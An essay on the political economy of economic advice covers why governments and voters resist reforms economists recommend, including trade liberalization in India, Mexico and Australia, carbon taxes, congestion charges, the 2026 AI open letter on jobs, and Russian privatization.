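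On December 6 Trump demanded a "giant" rate cut and declared that the country had deflation. But prices had risen 3.8% in the year to October on the Fed's preferred measure, and 3.3% without food and energy (Prokerala's *Trump presses Fed for a big rate cut* (2026)). According to Buchanan's *Trump Issues Desperate All-Caps Demand Over Economy* (2026), he wants lower rates partly to reduce the interest on about $40 trillion of government debt. Paying one percentage point less on all of it would save about $400 billion a year. The government in the simple model wants more jobs, but Barro and Gordon had also noticed the temptation to reduce the burden of debt. Surprise inflation reduces the real value of what a government owes, so lenders who expect it demand higher interest in advance.

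Economists expect the Fed to raise rates by another quarter point on December 9. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that the White House has scheduled Cook's hearing for December 14. If Trump then tries to fire her again, the courts may have to decide what counts as cause.

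## Voters could not tell who would gain: the trade reforms of the 1980s and 1990s

Opening a country to imports demands more of voters than making its central bank independent, which requires little of most of them. Some people will lose their jobs or businesses, others will do better, and few can tell in advance which group they will be in. Dozens of developing countries that had kept imports out for decades opened up anyway between about 1985 and 1995. In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explained how such a reform can be unpopular before it happens and popular afterwards.

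### How a reform that helps most people loses a vote

Suppose 100 voters are considering lower tariffs. Forty of them work in export industries and know they will gain 1 each. The other 60 work in protected industries. Twenty of these will move into exporting and gain 1 each, and the other 40 will lose 1 each. None of the 60 knows which group they will be in. The reform would leave 60 people better off and 40 worse off, for a net gain of 20.

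Each of the 60 has one chance in three of gaining 1 and two chances in three of losing 1, so each expects to lose a third on average. They all vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. If a government imposes it anyway, 20 of the 60 discover that they have gained. They join the 40 exporters, and a vote to keep the reform would pass by 60 to 40.

These voters know exactly how many people will gain, they aren't afraid of risk, and no lobby has misled them. But a textile worker can't easily find out how well she would do in another industry without first paying to train for it.

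Uncertainty can also make voters accept a reform that most of them will regret. Suppose 10 of 100 voters are sure to gain. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 4 each and 70 will lose 1 each, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain an average of 1/9, so everyone votes yes. Afterwards, the 70 who lost know it, and they have enough votes to repeal the reform. But a country that rejects a reform never learns who would have gained, so it keeps rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore think uncertainty favours the status quo.

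A promise to compensate the losers works only if voters believe it will be kept. In the first example, taking two-thirds of the gain from each of the 60 gainers would raise 40, enough to pay every loser 1. If they trusted the promise, the 60 unsure voters would expect a small gain and vote yes. But once the reform is in place, the gainers are a majority and can vote to stop paying. Voters who foresee this will reject the reform as before. Governments that promised low inflation had the same problem, which is called time inconsistency.

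As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik point to South Korea and Taiwan in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of open trade. That later support doesn't prove that most firms gained, because firms that went bankrupt were no longer around to complain. Reforms also encourage people to move into the activities that benefit from them, as Antonio Ciccone points out in a comment on the article, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004). A worker who has already paid to retrain may therefore vote to keep a reform that she would have rejected even if she had known exactly how it would affect her.

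### Waiting for someone else to pay

Sometimes everyone agrees that a policy can't last, but nobody changes it. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen's *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991) describes this as a war of attrition, in which each group waits for another to give in and accept most of the cost. Its main example is a large budget deficit that some group will have to pay higher taxes to close.

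Suppose closing the deficit will cost two groups 100 in total. The group that gives in first will pay 70 and the other will pay 30. Until then, inflation costs each group 5 a year. Holding out for another year costs a group 5 and could save it 40, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the other group will give in that year is more than one in eight. Neither knows how much the other is suffering, so both may hold out for years. If inflation gets worse and each year of delay costs 20, holding out is worthwhile only if that chance is more than one in two, so a crisis can end the delay.

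This argument applies better to budgets than to tariffs, because a government with a large deficit eventually runs out of lenders, while a country can keep high tariffs for generations. But many of the countries that opened to trade in the 1980s had also run out of lenders.

### Why so many countries opened at once

According to *The Trade Reform Wave of 1985-1995* (Irwin, 2022), many poor countries had restricted imports mainly to save foreign currency. Their governments fixed the exchange rate at a level that made imports cheap and exports expensive. Importers then wanted more dollars than exporters earned, so officials rationed dollars by requiring a licence for each purchase abroad. Devaluing the currency would have reduced the shortage by discouraging imports and encouraging exports, but governments feared inflation and many economists doubted that exports would rise. In the 1970s, foreign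 loans and high commodity prices covered the shortage in many countries. When the loans dried up and commodity prices fell in the early 1980s, governments had to import less or export more.

Economists had meanwhile collected two decades of evidence that import controls encouraged corruption and did not help exports. Developing countries began to devalue their currencies, then abolished import licences, and usually cut tariffs last. Their average tariff fell from 29.9% in 1983 to 11.3% in 2003. About two-thirds of this fall came from cuts that countries made on their own, without the reciprocal bargains the United States had used since 1934.

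Few businesses had asked for the trade reforms. Existing exporters were often too few to influence policy, and Irwin uses Fernandez and Rodrik's argument to explain why other firms stayed quiet. Firms that would become exporters at a realistic exchange rate could not yet know that they would.

International lenders mattered less than their critics and admirers assumed. Research that Irwin cites found that the International Monetary Fund's conditions on trade policy worked mainly in countries that already wanted to reform. The World Bank may have had more influence as an employer than as a lender, because some of its economists returned to their home countries and took senior government jobs.

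Irwin gives most of the credit to such officials, and Mexico is his best example. In 1982, when Mexico could no longer pay its foreign debts, the government put quotas on all imports. Several of its senior economic officials had studied at Cambridge under economists who favoured a closed economy. The next president relied on economists trained at American universities such as Yale and Chicago, and in 1985 his government began to remove the quotas. Both groups had advanced training in economics but had learned different theories. But the new president may have chosen his economists because he already leaned towards opening the economy.

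A few dictatorships opened up to trade much earlier, but most did not, even though they didn't need anyone's vote, and the wave of trade reform coincided with a wave of new democracies. This suggests that uncertain voters were not the main obstacle. Fernandez and Rodrik can partly answer this objection, because their argument also works if powerful interest groups make the decision instead of voters. But in many countries the officials and politicians who handed out import licences resisted hardest, and they knew what they would lose.

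### India, 1991

India had one of the strictest licensing systems outside the communist world. By one estimate, import licenses were worth 7% of national income to their holders in the mid-1960s. *Dismantling the License Raj* (Irwin 2025) shows that the government usually responded to a shortage of foreign currency by tightening the controls. The exception was 1966, when the World Bank made aid conditional on a devaluation and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi raised the price of a dollar by 57%. A second year of drought followed, and less aid arrived than India expected. The governing Congress Party did badly in the next election, and devaluation was politically taboo for years.

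In May 1990 Montek Singh Ahluwalia (1990), an economist who had worked at the World Bank, proposed a different approach in *Towards a Restructuring of Industrial, Trade, and Fiscal Policies*. He was an adviser to Prime Minister V. P. Singh, and Singh had just returned from Malaysia impressed by its growth. Ahluwalia's memo recommended replacing import licences with tariffs and then lowering the tariffs in stages, with a cheaper rupee to protect Indian industry during the change. Senior officials discussed the memo for two days in June, and every ministry objected to something. The commerce ministry wanted to keep its power over licences, for example, and the revenue department feared losing money. The officials shelved the proposal.

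Two months later Iraq invaded Kuwait. Oil prices soared, and Indians working in Kuwait stopped sending money home. India's reserves fell from $3.1 billion in August to $896 million by mid-January, enough for two weeks of imports. The government first responded in the traditional way, by restricting imports. From October importers had to deposit 50% of the value of most goods in advance, and by April 1991 the deposit had risen to 200%. Factories began to run short of materials.

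An election in June brought in a minority government under P. V. Narasimha Rao, a longtime socialist who told an aide that he didn't understand economics. He made Manmohan Singh finance minister and promised him a free hand, but said Singh would have to go if the policies failed. Singh had argued for a devaluation as early as 1964. On July 1 the central bank devalued the rupee by about 9%. The public outcry unnerved Rao, and on the morning of July 3 he asked Singh to stop a second devaluation, but the central bank was already carrying it out. The two devaluations raised the price of a dollar from 21.1 to 25.6 rupees in three days.

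That same day Singh decided to abolish export subsidies, and Ahluwalia, by then the top civil servant in the commerce ministry, suggested compensating exporters with tradable permits, called Exim scrips, to import restricted goods worth 30% of what they exported. An exporter who sold $100,000 of goods abroad could import $30,000 of machinery or sell the permit to another importer. If buyers paid a 20% premium, the permit was worth $6,000. Imports under the scheme could grow only as fast as exports, so it put no extra pressure on the reserves. Ahluwalia and his minister drafted the proposal and got the prime minister's signature in about eight hours.

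This compensation avoided the problem that Fernandez and Rodrik identified, because exporters got the permits as they exported and didn't have to trust a promise to pay them later. Firms that competed with imports also had little to fear at first. The devaluation made foreign goods more expensive, imported consumer goods stayed banned, and the average tariff took about a decade to fall from over 100% to around 40%.

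Voters had little to do with India's reforms. In a 1996 poll, only 19% of Indians had heard of them. Most politicians disliked the reforms, but the opposition parties disliked one another too much to unite against the government. In July 1991 the left walked out of a no-confidence vote because it did not want to side with Hindu nationalists, and the government survived by 241 votes to 111. Implementation depended on Amar Nath Varma, whom *The Road to the 1991 Industrial Policy Reforms and Beyond* (2018) calls "the indispensable bureaucratic enforcer". He ran a weekly committee in the prime minister's office that pushed decisions through reluctant ministries.

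Critics said the IMF had dictated the reforms, but Irwin concludes that it supported them without driving them. Singh's team did not open talks on a new loan until August, after the main announcements. Irwin's account relies heavily on the memories of the reformers, however, and they had reason to play down the Fund's role. A senior official had also advised Rao to act before asking for money, so that the reforms would not look like foreign orders. India's leaders knew what the Fund would approve, and they needed its money. Still, many governments in that position have done far less than they promised, and India kept reforming after the crisis passed.

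In India, the main obstacle to the advice had been the belief that devaluation would fail and import controls were necessary. Officials and firms that profited from the controls reinforced that belief, and academic economists largely shared it. In July 1991, 35 prominent left-leaning economists publicly opposed the devaluation and called for tighter import controls. India changed course when the controls had visibly reached their limit and a few officials who already had an alternative were in charge. One adviser in the finance ministry counted just six real enthusiasts for reform. Uncertainty about who would gain helps explain why so few businesses had pressed for reform, but it was a secondary obstacle.

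### Australia's public accounting

Australia took much longer to reform and did far more of the work in public. It had protected its manufacturers since the early twentieth century, and a government agency, the Tariff Board, advised on tariff rates. For decades the board mostly asked how much protection an industry needed. In the late 1960s its chairman, Alf Rattigan, a career civil servant, started asking what the protection cost everyone else.

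The board's main tool was the effective rate of protection, which measures how much tariffs raise the value a producer can add. Suppose a shirt costs $100 on the world market and contains $60 of cloth. Without protection, a shirtmaker has $40 left for wages and profit. With a 30% tariff on shirts and none on cloth, he can charge $130 and has $70 left, which is 75% more. The board began publishing these rates, which showed that some industries received several times as much help as others. It proposed to review the most protected industries first, but John McEwen, the powerful trade minister, resisted.

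In July 1973 a new Labor government cut every tariff by a quarter at once, mainly to reduce inflation. A small committee under Rattigan had prepared the plan in secret. A recession followed in 1974. Many people blamed the tariff cut for lost jobs, and the government imposed import quotas to protect clothing, footwear and cars. By the early 1980s the effective protection of clothing and footwear was above 100%.

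But the government had also replaced the Tariff Board with a stronger body, the Industries Assistance Commission. From 1974 ministers had to get a report from it before they gave an industry long-term help. The commission held public hearings, published its findings and had to consider the whole economy. Ministers could reject its advice and often did, but the public could now see what that would cost.

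Another Labor government made the big cuts. In 1988 it announced that most tariffs would fall to 10% or 15% by 1992, and in 1991 that most would fall to 5% by 1996. It gave the clothing and car industries more time, and gave displaced clothing workers retraining. The average effective protection of manufacturing fell from about 35% around 1970 to about 5% by 2000.

Concentrated interests were the main obstacle here, and the commission's reports helped weaken them. Consumers still had too little at stake to organize, as Mancur Olson's argument implies. But farmers and miners exported most of what they produced, and the reports gave them figures on how much tariffs added to their costs. Their lobbies campaigned for lower tariffs in the 1980s. The government had close ties to the unions and could bargain with them over wages and benefits. The opposition wanted faster cuts than the government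 did, so protected firms could not turn to it for support.

The commission did less about the uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik describe. It could calculate what a tariff was costing farmers, but not which clothing workers would find better jobs. A timetable of several years probably helped more, because people could look for other work before the tariffs fell. Publishing the costs was also not enough, since protection for clothing rose while the commission was documenting them. The reports led to deep and lasting cuts only after about twenty years, and only with a government willing to act.

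### Do crises cause reform?

Politicians and economists often say that governments reform only in a crisis. The record for trade is less tidy:

| Case | Shortage of foreign currency? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1957 | Severe | Cut import licences |
| India, 1966 | Severe | Devalued, then restored export subsidies two months later |
| Mexico, 1982 | Severe | Put quotas on all imports |
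| Australia, 1988 | No | Announced large tariff cuts |
| Colombia, 1989–91 | No | Opened to trade |
| India, 1991 | Severe | Devalued and began to abolish import licences |

Nigeria has had repeated crises and shortages of foreign currency without lasting reform. Australia is an imperfect example of reform without a crisis, because falling export prices had alarmed its government in 1986 and the 1991 tariff cuts came during a recession. But in 1974 a recession had led it to increase protection.

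The voting example can show why a crisis makes people willing to change policy but doesn't determine which policy they choose. Suppose every voter will lose a half in a crisis unless the government acts. The 60 uncertain voters expect to lose a third from lower tariffs, which is now better than doing nothing, so they vote yes. But they would also vote for tighter import controls, or any other policy, if it seemed likely to end the crisis with a smaller loss to them. India's officials chose differently in 1991 because they had different beliefs and had already prepared a plan.

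The evidence for the crisis hypothesis is better on budgets and inflation. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) studied a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to bring large deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, when they were new, or when they had a large majority. Rao's government was new but had no majority, so India fits only part of the pattern. Trade also differs from inflation in that a government can respond to a shortage of foreign currency with more import controls, at least for a while, but can't end very high inflation with more of the policy that caused it.

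The hypothesis is also hard to disprove. If a crisis doesn't lead to reform, defenders of the hypothesis can always say that the crisis wasn't bad enough.

### What happened to growth

Irwin's *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth?* (2019) reviews two decades of research on whether these reforms worked. In an updated version, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How can one tell if openness to trade helps economic growth* (2024), he concludes that reforming countries grew about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year faster. Several studies found that incomes were 10–20% higher after a decade.

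Results varied widely around these averages. In one of the main studies he covers, by Romain Wacziarg and Karen Horn Welch, growth was on average 1.4 percentage points higher after reform, but about half of the countries did not grow faster. Other researchers compared each reforming country with a weighted mix of similar countries that stayed closed. Ten years after opening, income was 21% higher in Mexico and 23% higher in Colombia than in their comparison groups. It was 76% higher in Indonesia, but Indonesia had oil and its comparison countries didn't, so the 1973 surge in oil prices probably explains some of the gap. African countries that opened late gained little or nothing.

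Most governments changed several policies at once, so it is hard to tell how much trade contributed. Wacziarg and Welch therefore looked separately at 22 cases in which countries changed little besides trade policy, and found similar results. Evidence from individual firms is more precise. In India, lower tariffs on materials and parts raised firms' productivity by 10.6%, while lower tariffs on finished goods, which exposed firms to more competition, raised it by 1.7%. But a study of firms can't show what happened to the workers who lost their jobs. Irwin's review doesn't cover inequality or poverty, and it has little on rich countries such as Australia, which had less catching up to do.

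Wacziarg and Welch found almost no extra growth in the first three years after reform, so a government could easily face an election before voters saw much benefit. In India, however, growth recovered quickly, from 1.3% in 1991–92 to more than 5% in each of the next two years, and governments of other parties kept the reforms after Congress lost power in 1996.

Most of this evidence arrived after governments had acted. Economists had long agreed that import controls were wasteful, but in 1992 Rodrik wrote that the direct efficiency gains from the recent reforms were still uncertain and probably small. Rudiger Dornbusch, who supported the reforms, admitted that attempts to measure their benefits had been frustrating. Singh and his counterparts elsewhere opened their economies without good evidence that doing so would speed up growth.

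## The public did not believe economists

Voters who are unsure who will gain from a reform may reject it even if they accept everything economists say about how it works. Many voters don't accept what economists say, which gives a politician who wants to stay in office a good reason to ignore the advice, whatever the lobbies want and whatever she believes herself.

In November 2016, Washington State held a vote that was close to a clean test of whether the public would accept economists' advice. Yoram Bauman, an economist, had led a campaign for a ballot measure that would tax carbon emissions and return the money, mostly through a lower sales tax. Economists had recommended this kind of policy for decades, and voters decided on it directly rather than through a legislature. They rejected it by 59% to 41%.

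### Caplan's argument

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gives the best-known explanation in his essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He thinks ignorant voters lean towards harmful policies such as tariffs, whereas many scholars had argued that their mistakes cancel out and do little harm. Suppose 10% of voters know that a tariff would hurt the country and the other 90% guess. If the guessers split evenly, the tariff gets 45% of the vote and fails. But if 60% of the guessers favor it, it gets 54% and passes.

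Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey that put the same questions to economists and the public. 47% of the public called "too many immigrants" a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists said it was not a reason at all. The public was also more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, and gloomier about the economy. In a policy paper with the same title, Caplan calls another of these errors, the belief that saving labour makes a country poorer, "make-work bias". Differences in income, job security, race and sex explained little of the gap between economists and the public.

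Many voters are confident in their beliefs and get angry when contradicted, though ignorance alone should make them unsure. Caplan argues that some false beliefs are pleasant to hold, and that in politics they do the believer almost no harm. Suppose a tariff would cost each of 100 million people $100, and one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the matter. A voter who wrongly supports the tariff then loses a thousandth of a cent on average. By contrast, someone who is wrong about the dangers of heavy drinking suffers the full harm of that mistake.

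This argument has a weak spot, because Caplan also thinks that people vote for what they believe is good for the country, not for themselves. The same vote has a one in 10 million chance of costing the country $10 billion, an average loss of $1,000. He therefore has to assume that voters care enough about the country to vote for its good, but not enough to question a belief they enjoy. That may well be true of many people, but it is a narrower claim than saying that voters lose nothing by being mistaken.

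Caplan would leave more decisions to markets, and he suggests letting a body like the Council of Economic Advisers strike down uneconomic laws. He admits that a majority is unlikely to vote to reduce its own power.

Critics can also object to treating economists' views as the correct answers, since a voter who wants less immigration for non-economic reasons has made no economic error. The biases are not fixed, either. Most Americans disapproved of the 2025 tariffs, although Caplan's theory suggests that tariffs should be popular.

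### Telling people what economists think

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared how 41 leading economists and representative samples of about 1,000 American households responded to 19 policy statements, which were worded slightly more simply for the households. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. Politics explained little of this gap, which was still 30 points when the households were limited to Democrats who trusted markets, whose political views resembled the economists'.

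For three of the statements, they told a separate sample that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer:

| Statement | Economists who agreed | Public who agreed | Public who agreed after hearing the experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 23% | 26% |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) made Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% | 51% |
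| Stock prices are hard to predict | 100% | 55% | 42% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% | Not tested |
| School vouchers would help most students | 51% | 56% | Not tested |

The expert view moved opinion by a few points on the first two and in the wrong direction on the third.

The gap also tended to be wider where fewer economists were unsure. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If the public splits evenly on a question, the gap is zero when economists also split evenly and 50 points when they are unanimous. The pattern therefore probably explains less than it seems to about Alan Blinder's rule that economists have the least influence where they agree most.

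Seventy percent of the public expected fuel standards to make cars more expensive. In a follow-up question, Sapienza and Zingales asked those who preferred standards whether they would accept a gasoline tax if the government promised to cut their other taxes by the same amount. Only 17% changed their minds. Of the rest, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they didn't trust experts.

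This evidence suggests that distrust of economists was a smaller problem than distrust of government. Economists who call a carbon tax cheaper usually assume that the government will return the revenue, but the public doubted that it would. People also doubt promises to compensate those who lose from trade reform.

The survey also supports the idea of different goals. Among those who thought NAFTA had hurt the average citizen, 20% said this was because they were worse off themselves. These respondents may have been answering a different question from the one economists answered.

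### Ignoring experts when money is at stake

Survey respondents usually gain nothing by answering accurately, and they may suspect economists of having an agenda. Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024), in *I know best*, designed an experiment to deal with both problems. In November 2020 they asked 3,000 Americans whether unemployment and inflation would be higher or lower that month than in October. A correct answer could earn $10. They then asked some participants whether they would switch their answer if at least 90% of a group of economists made the opposite prediction. The economists worked at institutions such as the Federal Reserve and would be making their own predictions with the same incentives, so they had no reason to mislead anyone.

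When the threshold was 90% of economists, only 24% of participants would switch to the economists' view on unemployment and 34% on inflation. With a threshold of 60%, the figures were 21% and 28%. Other participants could follow people of about their own age instead of economists, and 14–16% would do so. Among young, college-educated Democrats, 40% would follow economists on unemployment, compared with 12% of older Republicans without a degree.

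Half of the participants were at least 75% confident in their own unemployment forecast. Someone who is exactly 75% confident and refuses to switch to the forecast of a nearly unanimous group of economists implies that such a group is right at most 75% of the time. Even among the less confident half, only 30% would switch on unemployment, so overconfidence doesn't explain the result. Most participants (71%) had predicted that unemployment would rise, but it fell from 6.9% to 6.7%.

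The direction of a one-month change is hard for anyone to forecast, so it is more reasonable to doubt economists about that than about rent control. But the result does show that suspicion of economists' motives can't fully explain why people ignore them, because most people still didn't listen when the experiment removed the suspected motive.

People also tend to choose advisers who agree with them. *The Expert and The Charlatan* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2020) compared expert advice on economic problems with "populist" advice, which matched common beliefs. Agranov and colleagues report that participants strongly tended to choose the populist answers.

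### Missing the indirect effects

Voters may also misjudge policies for reasons that have little to do with trust. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster, 2018) argues that people notice a policy's direct effect on them but underestimate how much it will change other people's behaviour.

They tested this with laboratory games like this one. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, they get 9 each, and if neither does, they get 5 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets 3 and the other gets 11. Each player gets more by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 5.

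A tax of 1 on cooperating and 4 on refusing lowers every payoff, but cooperating now pays more whatever the other player does (8 instead of 7 if the other cooperates, 2 instead of 1 if the other refuses). Both players therefore cooperate and get 8 each, up from 5 without the tax. But a voter who assumes that everyone will go on refusing expects the tax to cut her payoff from 5 to 1. In the experiment, a majority voted for the game without the tax. Subjects underestimated how much the tax would change other players' behavior, and when the researchers changed those beliefs, votes changed too.

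In *The Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija describe a similar mistake outside the laboratory, using three surveys of American city and suburban residents. Only a minority of respondents thought that a large increase in their region's housing would lower prices or rents, while large majorities in both parties supported price controls. Respondents' views about supply were weak and unstable, unlike those of Caplan's confident voter. They seem more like that voter in blaming developers and landlords, a view they held much more firmly.

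### The carbon tax statement of 2019

If the problem is that people don't know what economists think, a public statement should help. In January 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* published a statement by economists calling for a carbon tax. The original signers included 27 Nobel laureates and every living former chair of the Federal Reserve, and more than 3,500 economists eventually signed. They wanted a tax that would rise every year and replace less efficient regulations, with all the revenue going back to Americans in equal payments.

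Congress never passed such a tax, and in 2022 it chose subsidies instead. Industry lobbying and Republican opposition to new taxes would have made passing one difficult in any case. But Sapienza and Zingales had already tested the statement's basic message, that nearly all experts prefer a carbon tax, and it raised support by three points.

Canada has tried equal payments, which were meant to win over people who expected to lose from a carbon tax. From 2019 it charged for carbon in provinces without their own system and returned most of the money to households. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed Canadians before and after the charge began and found that many didn't know about the rebates or underestimated them. Telling people the true amount did not increase support, and may have reduced it among Conservatives. In March 2025 Mark Carney, an economist who had run two central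 banks, became prime minister and scrapped the consumer charge on his first day. He knew the economists' case, but he was about to face an election against an opponent who had campaigned for years to "axe the tax".

### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a much vaguer statement. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster, with large-scale job losses as well as big gains in living standards. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organizers. Within days, almost 2,000 people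 had signed the statement, including some as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

Unlike the 1930 petition, which asked Congress to reject a particular bill, this statement names no policy, so nobody can say whether a government has followed it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reads it mainly as a demand for better information. Its signers are also less obviously disinterested than those of 1930. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers.

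Several economists objected to the AI open letter. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution complained that policymakers would act before they had any idea what they were doing. Noah Smith refused to sign because he didn't want to endorse proposals he hadn't seen. He argues in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that nobody can steer AI towards helping workers, because inventors can't predict how businesses will use their inventions. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, published an edited version of the letter in geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, replacing the call to steer AI with a call to build the capacity to respond quickly. Basharzad, in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, wanted clear evidence of widespread harm before governments did anything.

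The disagreement is mostly about whether governments can wait and then catch up. Korinek argues that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The critics are right that employment figures in mid-2026 showed no broad loss of jobs, but those figures can't settle a claim about the next ten years. Brynjolfsson's data showed employment falling by more than 4% a year among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. At a Senate hearing in mid-2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said the pattern looked more like slow hiring than layoffs and might have begun before the main AI models came out (Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026)).

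Economists didn't agree on a forecast either. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 economists the month before, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Since July, members of Congress have introduced several bills:

- In August Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)).
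- In September Senator Mark Kelly proposed a trust fund for workers, with money from the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026)).
- In October Senator Ron Wyden proposed paying unemployment benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, instead of the usual limit of 26 (Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

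The bill that comes closest to meeting the statement's request for better understanding would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose when AI contributed to a mass layoff. But Senator Jim Banks had introduced it the previous December, before the statement.

California went further on September 30, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws meant to protect workers from AI-related job losses and surveillance. The federal government was relying on a voluntary accord with technology leaders (ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored bills in the package, so an organized interest probably helped them more than a list of Nobel laureates did.

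Many Americans already feared for their jobs, and Wyden cited that fear when he introduced his bill, so public disbelief was not the obstacle here. Politicians lacked specific advice with a consensus behind it. More such advice may come from the private Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which plans to produce policy playbooks over the next year. Its leaders are Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who signed the statement, and Paul Ryan, a former Speaker of the House.

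### Congestion charging: support after the fact

Drivers who enter a crowded city centre slow everyone else down and don't pay for the delay. William Vickrey, who later won a Nobel prize, began arguing in the 1950s that cities should charge them. New York's legislature did not pass a plan to do so in 2008, but approved another in 2019. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it in June 2024, weeks before a $15 charge was due to start and five months before an election. After the election she revived it at $9, and it began in January 2025.

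Support in the city rose soon afterwards. In a Siena poll in December 2024, about a third of New York City voters supported the charge and more than half opposed it. In March 2025, 42% wanted to keep it and 35% wanted to end it, although voters across the state still leaned towards ending it. The two polls asked different questions, and President Trump had ordered an end to the charge between them, which may have led more Democrats to support it. But people had also seen the charge work. The transit authority counted about 11% fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year.

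Other cities provide better evidence. Edinburgh held a referendum on a congestion charge in 2005, before residents had experienced one, and 74% voted no. Stockholm held its referendum in 2006, after a seven-month trial in which traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. Roughly a third of residents had supported the charge before the trial, but it won 53% of the vote, and support later rose to around 70%. But in Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013, 57% voted against it the next year, though the city kept it.

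Drivers can see emptier streets within weeks of a congestion charge, while nobody can see the climate damage that a carbon tax prevents. That is a more likely reason for the different reactions than familiarity, because Canadians had six years to get used to their carbon charge. The explanation also fits the experiment by Dal Bó and his colleagues, because a congestion charge looks like a pure cost until other drivers change their behaviour.

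In New York and Stockholm, the main obstacle was that voters didn't believe the congestion charge would help them. Economists never persuaded them that it would. Politicians imposed the charge anyway, in New York's case just after an election, and many voters changed their minds once they could judge its effect on traffic for themselves.

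## The advice was incomplete or wrong

People who ignore economists are sometimes right, though the New Yorkers who came round to the congestion charge had misjudged it. Gustav Cassel spent years predicting that a shortage of newly mined gold would cause harm, but the harm did not come in the way he expected. Critics think more recent advice was worse. Charles Ferguson, who directed *Inside Job*, a documentary about the 2008 financial crisis, wrote in a 2026 column that mainstream economics has "an appalling track record". By his account, economists told the public that globalization would lift all boats, that industrial policy never works and that deregulation could not cause a financial crisis.

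Governments often followed this advice, so its failures do little to explain why good advice is ignored. But politicians who remember those failures have a reason to hesitate over the next recommendation.

### Reforms that change who has power

Economists usually advise governments to remove distortions, such as monopolies and price controls, that keep money and labour from their best use. *Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) argues that this advice leaves out how a reform changes politics. Unions, for example, raise their members' wages above those of similar workers, and many economists want to limit their power to do this. But higher wages are one of the main reasons people join unions, and unions helped bring democracy to countries from Western Europe to Brazil and South Africa. A government that weakens unions may get a more efficient labour market but lose a counterweight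 to large employers.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's two-period model, today's policy affects welfare today and shifts political power, which determines tomorrow's policy. Suppose a reform raises national income by 10 today and enriches an industry that already has a lot of influence. If the industry then uses the money to win rules that cost the country 15 tomorrow, the reform does more harm than good. Acemoglu and Robinson think this danger is greatest when a reform favours groups that are already dominant.

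Russia in the 1990s is one of the main examples. Boris Yeltsin won the presidency in 1991 and set out to sell thousands of state firms. Most economists favoured private ownership and argued mainly about how fast to go. Some expected privatization to take politics out of the economy, because politicians would no longer control firms. In late 1992 the government offered every adult vouchers to bid for shares. But the law also let workers and managers buy 51% of a firm's voting shares at a discount, so insiders got most of the assets.

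In 1995 the Russian government borrowed from banks, using its shares in twelve very profitable firms as security. It never intended to repay the loans. The banks could then sell the shares, and they sold several of the largest holdings to themselves in auctions that ignored or disqualified outside bidders. Workers owned half of the average Russian firm in 1994, but only 36% in 1999.

The new owners seem to have invested heavily at first, so economists were partly right about efficiency. But Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the sudden inequality, and how the owners had become rich, turned Russians against reform and helped Vladimir Putin build an authoritarian regime. Because so few people owned the most valuable assets, he could also easily retake control of the economy. Economists who supported privatization can fairly object that they never recommended rigged auctions, but anyone advising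 a weak government should have expected insiders to try to rig them.

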